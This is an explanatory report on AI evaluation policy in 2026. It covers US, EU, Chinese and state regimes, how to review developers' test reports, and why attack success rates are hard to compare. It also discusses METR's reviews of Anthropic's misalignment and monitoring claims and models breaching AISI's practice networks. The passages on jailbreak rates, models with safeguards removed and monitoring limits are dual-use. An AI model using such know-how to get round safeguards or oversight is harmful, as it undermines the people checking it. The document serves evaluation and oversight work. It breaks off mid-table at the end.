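By late August the testing programme was running in some form. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA had taken a key role in it, and that the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the participating companies. So a benchmark of some kind is probably in use, but outsiders don't know its tasks, scoring or threshold.

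The administration has resisted disclosing more. The framework isn't classified, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the order doesn't require publishing it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

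There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. A list of the best tests for hacking ability would help hackers. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test questions. European car makers knew every speed and gear change in the test for their cars, and they spent years finding its loopholes.

If a benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether it measures the right thing. When EPA tested tap water for the wrong chemical, other people could discover the mistake because the method was public. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could last until someone with a security clearance noticed it and had a reason to speak up.

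Some test results that used to be public may now be secret too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, signed new testing agreements with developers in May. NIST (2026) said that developers frequently gave the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter from the senator about reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are right, the public has lost one of the few sources it could compare with developers' own results.

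Meanwhile, the existing tests were becoming outdated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that Irregular, a testing company, had released a new cyber benchmark. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standardised way to measure what an attacker gains by getting round a model's safeguards. The government's benchmark will also need regular replacement as models' hacking skills improve, and companies planning a release will have to trust that somebody is replacing it.

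### Auditors who arrive before the standards

On or shortly before September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a further voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the signing on September 30.

On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord's main promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. They have until the end of January 2027 to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they are following the accord.

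So the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), citing Semafor, noted that nobody had fully defined the "key areas" of model safety that the controls are supposed to monitor.

A month is a very short interim period, but an auditor can use it to read documents and meet staff. The lack of a definition for "key areas" matters more, because auditors hired to check those areas will have to ask their client what they are, and six clients may each give a different answer. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes the auditors' job in the White House's words, which sound like continuous supervision, though an annual review of paperwork would arguably meet the same description.

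### Three bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

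The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally or released it, and the model would have to meet government standards. Most of these requirements would start only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the current scheme is officially voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

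Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But 18 months is ambitious compared with the other cases. California needed three years to settle on a method of counting plastic particles, and the phone industry needed seven to agree on how to position a phone against a plastic head in tests. If the SAFE AI Act passed unchanged, the more likely problem is that the deadline would arrive with the standards unfinished, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules. The draft partly allows for this, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

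A sound test is most urgent under the MONITOR Act, because a bad result would keep a product off the market. Lofgren's objection to SB 1047 is strongest in such a case.

The FRONTIER Act's supporters hope to avoid a fixed protocol. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," said Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, in a statement about the bill's July version carried by Capitol Releases. Freedman wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, and verifiers could update them without waiting for a regulator. But cannabis growers used a competitive market in laboratories to find the one with the highest THC readings. How well such a market works for AI would depend largely on who picks the verifier, who pays, and whether anyone compares verifiers by having them test the same model.

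### China's question banks and pass marks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The authorities can issue a warning and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

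China's measures did not include a test when the filing duty began in August 2023. Companies filed anyway, and Baidu opened its chatbot to the public at the end of that month. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document containing a test, TC260-003, on February 29, 2024, about six and a half months after the duty began.

The document lists 31 risks under five headings: content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state; discrimination; commercial wrongdoing; infringement of people's rights; and inaccurate answers in specialised fields. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and refresh it at least once a month. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

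A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set for the test. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

There are requirements for training data as well. Reviewers have to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% acceptable.

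The protocol has gaps. The company writes both the questions and the procedure for judging the answers, so a 93% from one company can't be compared with a 96% from another, whose questions may have been easier. Random drawing also gives a weak model some chance of passing. A model that answers 89% of the questions in a very large bank acceptably will reach 90% on about one in six draws of 1,000 questions. A company that drew five times with this model and kept the best result would pass about 60% of the time.

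A company can also tune its model to the questions it wrote. It can fix wrong answers one by one until the score reaches 90%, and the model may be no better on questions outside the bank. Monthly updates to the bank make this harder, but the company writes those too.

Most of the evidence that developers tune their models to the test is anecdotal. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models themselves. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the company asked its peers, guessed, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt some months later. The company adjusted its model to satisfy the examiner, but whether that also made the model safer for ordinary users depends on how closely the officials' questions resembled the questions users actually ask.

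The committee's document has since become a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued on April 25, 2025 and effective November 1. The "T" marks it as recommended, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

China was able to set pass marks quickly largely because of what it chose to measure. A reviewer can judge within a minute whether an answer about a political leader is acceptable. Finding out whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work takes experts, equipment and a comparison with people who don't have the model. The Chinese pass marks therefore don't show that Europe or California could have developed a test of dangerous capabilities just as quickly.

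### Duty dates and protocol dates

International guidance on AI testing is improving, but it doesn't yet fill the gaps in these laws. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It explains how to choose a test, design the protocol, experiment with elicitation and find faults in the code. A regulator could borrow from it, but two laboratories could follow its advice on designing a protocol and still produce different ones.

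| Regime | Start of the duty | Date of a common test protocol | Left to the developer or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | None; the Code of Practice of July 2025 sets general conditions | Tasks, number of attempts, scoring, alarm thresholds |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | None, and no agency has power to impose one | The whole test method, within the developer's own framework |
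| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | None; a state office can make rules | The test method, unless the office's rules settle it |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | No duty; the scheme is voluntary | Due August 1, 2026; classified | Tasks, scoring and threshold are unknown to the public |
| US accord with six companies | No legal duty; auditors promised by December 31, 2026 | Companies' own control standards promised by the end of January 2027 | The "key areas" that the controls must monitor |
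| China, generative AI measures | August 15, 2023 | February 29, 2024; national standard in force November 1, 2025 | The questions themselves and the procedure for judging answers |

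## Judging an AI test report filed without a common protocol

Current AI laws leave most test methods to the developer, so readers of a model report have to work out what the developer did before they can interpret the result. These readers might be officials, journalists or companies choosing a supplier, and they usually can't rerun the test. The checks that exposed problems in hospital and factory reports help less here, because most need many reports or several years of data, and an AI reviewer may have only one report on a new model.

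A reviewer can start with STREAM, a reporting standard for AI tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover only how clearly a developer describes a test. A developer could in principle meet all of them with a useless test, so a reviewer still has to judge the test itself.

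### Eight questions in order

Most of these questions come from STREAM. Those that can make the rest irrelevant come first. For example, there is no point in calculating the error margin on a score if it came from a different model than the one under review.

1. What threat does the test stand for? A biology score matters only if it is connected to something a person could do with the model's help. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning. One sample question, with the sensitive parts removed, would have helped a lot.

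2. Which version of the model did the developer test? A developer may keep training a model after the test, and the product's name won't reveal this. Names are unreliable in any case. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, a survey of public test results, give the example of one model that can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places.

3. Which safeguards were active? A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test made up of them. Its score may then jump as soon as someone finds a way round the safeguards. Ask for results without them, and ask whether the scorer counted a refusal as a wrong answer.

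4. How strong was the elicitation? Look for the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing effort. A low score after weak elicitation is not very reassuring, because a determined user might do better. A high score after weak elicitation is still a warning.

5. How did the testers score the answers? The report should give the number of questions, the answer format and the grader. If people did the grading, it should state how often they agreed with each other. If another AI model did it, the developer should have compared its marks with human ones.

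6. How uncertain is the number? Suppose a model gets 20 of 33 questions right, or 61%. If the questions are a fair sample of those the developer could have asked, the 95% range runs from about 44% to 77%. Two models could differ by ten points on such a test through luck alone.

7. How well do people do on the same test? Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether anyone should worry. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. But on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model. So check that the people and the model took the same test.

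8. What result would have changed the conclusion? If the developer can't name one, it might have released the model whatever the test showed. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic has published a threshold for each test. A reader would also need to know how several results combine, for example whether one bad score out of six would have been enough.

### A virology test that hid an improvement

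The answer format can affect a test's results more than it seems to. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures whether a model can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used a format in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

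SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. The newer model, o3, scored 44%, about a quarter higher than o1's 35%.

The recommended format is harder because any combination of the listed answers might be correct. Suppose a question about a failed loaf of bread lists five possible causes. If exactly one is right, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more causes might be right, there are 31 possible answers and a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. A model with partial knowledge also scores lower, because recognising one cause isn't enough.

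Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is plausible, although a score of 59% leaves room for improvement in principle. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. The format is probably the main reason the improvement disappeared, but it may not be the only one.

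OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI didn't warn in the report that the easier format might not separate the two models. It did give a clear explanation of this kind for another test in the same report, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers.

When a new model scores the same as an old one, a reviewer should look at the format before concluding that nothing has changed. A reviewer who saw 59% in one document and 44% in another could just as easily conclude, mistakenly, that o3 had got worse.

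### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-teaming results often come as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having made the model misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that conclusions about relative safety drawn from these rates often have no sound basis. For example, if one developer reports 3% and another reports 12%, those figures may not justify concluding that the first model is four times safer.

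They compare the problem to a medical trial, where nobody would accept that a new drug is better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one. People regularly make that kind of comparison with attack success rates. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each developer has measured it accurately.

The most obvious difference is the number of attempts, as in the hidden-word exercise. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 99.5% in fifty. Developers with identical models could therefore honestly report 10%, 65% or 99.5%.

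A reviewer can calculate one of these figures from another only if every harmful request has about the same chance of success. Suppose that one request in ten succeeds every time and the other nine never do. The rate for single attempts is again 10%, but the rate for fifty attempts at each request is also 10%. In an experiment with 100 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat across a range of model settings, while the spread of success rates among requests changed greatly. To convert one rate into another, a reviewer therefore needs the results for each request.

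A developer that includes many mild requests, which a model might reasonably answer, will also get a different rate from one that includes only extreme ones. To compare rates, the test conditions have to match too, including how much the testers knew about the model and how much time they had.

The reported rate also depends on the judge, which may be a person, another AI model or a simple program that looks for certain phrases. Suppose two models both misbehave on 2% of attempts, and a different judge scores each model. Both judges catch every case, but one also counts 1% of harmless replies as misbehaviour and the other counts 10%. The reported rates will be about 3% and 12%, although the models misbehave equally often.

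Judges can also agree perfectly on the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any reply that contains the word "hibiscus".

Attack success rates, like the early hospital infection rates, are more useful for comparing one organisation's results over time than for comparing organisations. For example, a reviewer can compare a developer's rates before and after it adds a safeguard, provided the requests, judge and number of attempts stay the same. A reviewer can better rank two developers using results from an outsider who tested both models in the same way.

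### How much developers disclose

Three studies have measured how much of this information readers actually get.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts checked the report separately and then settled disagreements with the third author. The team also sent its findings to the companies for comment.

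Of the 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have overturned its conclusions. Even on the best-described tests, OpenAI met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

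The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. Three reports from one spring are also a small sample, and all three analysts had helped write the standard. The analysts thought that reporting had become more detailed over time, but the developers could have improved quickly by copying each other. For example, only Google DeepMind gave error ranges for the virology test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

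In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully they described the circumstances of the testing. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), the reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. The last two kinds of information matter most when a developer hires an outside evaluator.

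The largest study, a June 2026 survey by Reuel and colleagues, covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They checked whether the public record contained the minimum settings needed to rerun each test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are only the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

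Outside checks were also rare, with 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs reported by only one party. Among 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, about half had scores that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6% of them.

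The survey draws on databases and leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in a footnote elsewhere. Its figures also may not represent safety testing well, because most of the benchmarks measure ordinary abilities such as mathematics, and independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks. Still, security concerns can't explain most of these gaps, since publishing a temperature setting would do little to help anyone build a weapon.

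More recent reports on the most capable models are longer but still have this problem. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call the disclosure for Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview the most cooperative they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety results, because Anthropic had redacted key passages and relied heavily on its own methods.

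### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR, an evaluation organisation, has read some of what Anthropic withholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15. One section argues that these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The argument is based partly on the claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any harm.

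Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

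The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, and examples that the company had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was low, but for different reasons. Someone who read only the public version might have relied on the monitoring to keep later models safe. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, that protection will shrink as the models improve.

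The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking it.

An earlier METR review is a good example of judging a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in any key field.

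Withheld text also affected what readers could learn about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

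In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can check little of the reasoning. The evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

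### Reasons for omissions and what to ask for instead

Anthropic said it made those redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial concern, and possibly a safety concern if faster competition leaves less time for testing. Elicitation details can also help competitors, because a method that improves test results may also improve a product.

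Security is the strongest reason for withholding material, since a detailed biological question could help someone planning harm. But it rarely justifies withholding everything. A developer can remove a pathogen's name and leave the rest of the question, as OpenAI has done.

Developers also worry about contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then repeat a memorized answer rather than work it out. This risk justifies keeping most of a test private, but publishing one question out of 33 would do little harm. The risk is also a reason for developers to disclose how far their training data overlap with public tests. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that no major developer disclosed this overlap adequately.

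Lack of time is probably a common reason for leaving details out of a report, though a weak one. Companies prepare model reports while rushing to release, with contributions from several teams and outside evaluators. STREAM includes a three-page reporting template, and a developer could fill in most of it, such as the number of questions and the answer format, before the test begins.

Developers may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a fixed rule, which makes it harder to say in advance what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk. The developer could depart from it but would have to explain why.

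A developer with a good reason to keep material from the public can show it to a third party, who checks it and publishes a statement about what they found. This is called attestation, and STREAM counts a sensitive detail as disclosed if a third party has attested to it. A useful attestation should name the material the third party saw, describe their access and state whether the withheld parts affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a good example of such a statement about withheld parts: except where METR notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

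A third party can also ask a developer direct questions about how it tested a model. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

The value of an attestation depends on the independence of the person who provides it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to reading its reviews, which have included findings that Anthropic would presumably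 have preferred not to see published. A reviewer should treat an attestation from a group like METR as evidence from an informed witness with some ties to the company, and give more weight to one from a public body with legal powers.

A developer should make a weaker claim when nobody outside the company can see its evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this as a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Under their proposal, material should be public if it is safe to publish, and sensitive material should go to confidential reviewers. A claim based on material that even those reviewers can't see may appear as background, but not as proof that a model is below a danger threshold. Reviewers of model reports can apply the same rule without anyone's permission, by writing down the strongest claim that the disclosed evidence supports and comparing it with the developer's.

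### A filled-in review

Larkfield, an invented company, releases an invented model called Heron 3. Its model report contains this passage:

"We tested a late version of Heron 3, with its standard safeguards, on 60 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It answered 29 correctly (48%) and declined to answer nine, which we scored as incorrect. That score is below both our alarm level of 50% and the expert average of 55%. We conclude that Heron 3 does not provide serious help with biological misuse."

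| Question | What Larkfield disclosed | Reviewer's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Biological misuse"; no sample question | Troubleshooting is only part of the threat. Ask for one question with the sensitive details removed. |
| Model version | "A late version" | Ask for the exact version and a list of changes made before release. |
| Safeguards | On; nine refusals scored as wrong | The most serious problem. Heron 3 got 29 of the 51 questions it answered right, which is 57%. |
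| Elicitation | Nothing | Customers can use Heron 3 with web search. Ask whether the tested version had it, and how many attempts it got. |
| Scoring | Multiple choice, one answer from four | A random guess succeeds 25% of the time. Ask for results in a format that requires every correct answer. |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | With 60 questions, the 95% range around 48% is about 36% to 61%, which includes the alarm level. |
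| Human baseline | "Expert average of 55%" | Ask who the experts were, how many took part, and whether they had the same questions, time and tools. |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Alarm level of 50% | Ask when Larkfield chose this level and what it would have done if the model had scored 52%. |

The evidence supports only the claim that a late version of Heron 3, with its safeguards on, answered 29 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Larkfield's broader conclusion may still be true, but the report doesn't establish it.

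The reviewer should ask about the refusals first. If Heron 3 would do as well on the nine questions it refused as it did on the others, its score without safeguards would be about 57%, above both the alarm level and the expert average. Larkfield can check this by running the same 60 questions on the released version with the safeguards off, which should take very little time. If Larkfield considers the result too sensitive to publish, it can show the result to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's statement. Until Larkfield publishes either the result or the statement, the reviewer should record the biological risk as unresolved rather than low.

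## Writing an AI test protocol that can be revised

A common protocol would have settled most of the questions about Heron 3 before Larkfield ran its test. But any protocol starts to go out of date once it is in use, and regulators kept the tar and earplug tests for decades after their faults were known. Car and hospital regulators have replaced a test, or the baseline behind it, without losing track of the old results, and AI regulators can copy some of what they did.

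### Changing a test without losing the old numbers

In September 2017, Europe began replacing its laboratory driving test for new car models with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a longer test at higher speeds that usually gave a higher CO2 figure for the same car. Car makers' CO2 limits were still based on the old test until 2020, so each car needed two CO2 figures, one for each test.

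The Commission's research centre wrote a computer model that used a car's WLTP results to simulate its result on the old cycle. The manufacturer declared an old-cycle figure too. If the simulated figure was no more than 4% above the declared one, the authorities accepted the declaration. If the gap was larger, the manufacturer could run the old test on rollers. Authorities also chose some cars at random for a physical check.

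The EU then converted the limits:

new target = average WLTP emissions in 2020 × (old target ÷ average old-cycle emissions in 2020)

Suppose a manufacturer's cars averaged 100 grams per kilometre on the old cycle and 120 on the new one, and its old target was 95. Its new target is 120 × 95 ÷ 100, or 114. The manufacturer is about 5% over its target on either cycle, so the new test alone doesn't make the target easier or harder to meet.

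The overlap gave manufacturers a reason to inflate their WLTP figures. Later targets were percentage cuts from the new starting point, so a high WLTP figure in 2020 would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found that manufacturers were declaring WLTP figures about 4.5% higher on average than the ones they had measured. Lawmakers responded by basing the starting point on measured figures.

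Europe introduced its on-road test more gradually. A car drives on public roads with portable equipment on its exhaust to measure nitrogen oxides. From early 2016 manufacturers had to run this test and report the results, but no car could fail. From September 2017 new models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. In 2020 the multiple fell to 1.5, which allowed only for errors in the portable equipment, and later to 1.43. Regulators therefore had about a year and a half of results before any car could fail the test.

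US hospital infection data needed a new baseline, though the test itself could stay the same. The CDC divides a hospital's infections by the number it would expect from national data, much as Pennsylvania did with its statewide rate. For bloodstream infections from central lines, the expected number was based on data from 2006 to 2008. By 2014, hospitals nationally had only about half the expected number, so an average hospital looked excellent. The CDC recalculated its expectations from 2015 data, and hospitals could calculate their 2015 ratio on both baselines. For example, a hospital with 12 infections might have scored 0.5 on the old baseline and 1.0 on the new one. The CDC has since reset the baseline again, using 2022 data.

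### Dated references, expiry dates and parallel running

A dated reference in a law specifies one edition of a standard, as EPA's earplug rule does with ANSI's 1974 method. An undated reference means whichever edition is current, so the legal requirement changes when the publisher revises the standard. US federal agencies normally can't use undated references, because a regulation can incorporate only the edition of a standard that the government approved. EPA would therefore have needed a new regulation to follow ANSI's later methods.

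*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends numbering test versions as software engineers do. In version 2.1.3, a redesign of the test changes the first number, an addition or adjustment changes the second, and a bug fix changes the third. As a compromise, a law could cite version 2.1 and accept bug fixes automatically, while any larger change would need a public decision.

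An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep or revise a test protocol. EPA has to issue a new list of unregulated drinking-water contaminants every five years, so it has to reconsider the list even if nobody petitions it. The FDA's short list of tobacco chemicals has no such date. But an expiry date does little if renewal is a formality. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and its members can confirm a standard that few people have re-examined.

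Parallel running means using the old and new tests on the same things for a while. METR has already done this with an AI test. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, removed 15 that were faulty or easy to cheat on, and changed the software that runs the tests. It published the old and new estimates side by side.

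| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor could link these columns. If a law had set a threshold of three hours, the same GPT-5 model would have been below it in December and above it in February. So a threshold has to expire when the task set it was written for is replaced.

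METR's exercise also shows two obstacles to parallel running. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. When it ran the old tasks on both sets of software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software, although the choice of tasks affected results more overall. A regulator that wants to link old and new AI tests should therefore require developers to keep withdrawn models available to testers, and require every report to record the testing software used.

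### How quickly an AI test wears out

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, time horizons will grow about tenfold in one year (2^(12/3.6)) and about a hundredfold in two. A test written around two-hour tasks would be used a year later on models that can do 20-hour tasks.

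The doubling time seems fairly solid. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would put a year's growth in the horizon between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because errors in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a good reason not to write a legal threshold in hours.

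The progress represented by a tenfold increase in task length also varies with the starting length. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The measure mostly covers software, so it doesn't prove that a test of laboratory biology would stop being useful as quickly.

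METR's own tests have quickly become too easy, however. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the task set was nearly saturated by early March. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months thought that prediction was much too low.

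Official forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI had cut this to 4.7 months by February, and that newer models then exceeded the projections. The first estimate implied growth of a little under threefold a year, and the second nearly sixfold. A regulator who had used the November figure to decide how long a test would remain useful would have been relying on an outdated estimate by February.

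AISI's practice networks give a more concrete measure. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI then built a series of harder networks. On December 1, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

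Both models ran without their cyber safeguards, faced no active defenders, and got extra starting access through a setup error. So the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public product, or that the models could defeat a well-staffed company's defenses. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same network, and the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models went from a first success on the small network to reliable success on the hardest in about eight months.

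Even if a test were in use for only six months, AI models' time horizons would roughly triple in that time at the current pace.

### What to fix and what to let expire

Only the tasks and pass marks in a protocol go out of date that quickly. Whatever models can do in 2028, a reader will still need to know which model a developer tested, with which tools and how many attempts.

| Part of the protocol | Treatment | Reason |
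|---|---|---|
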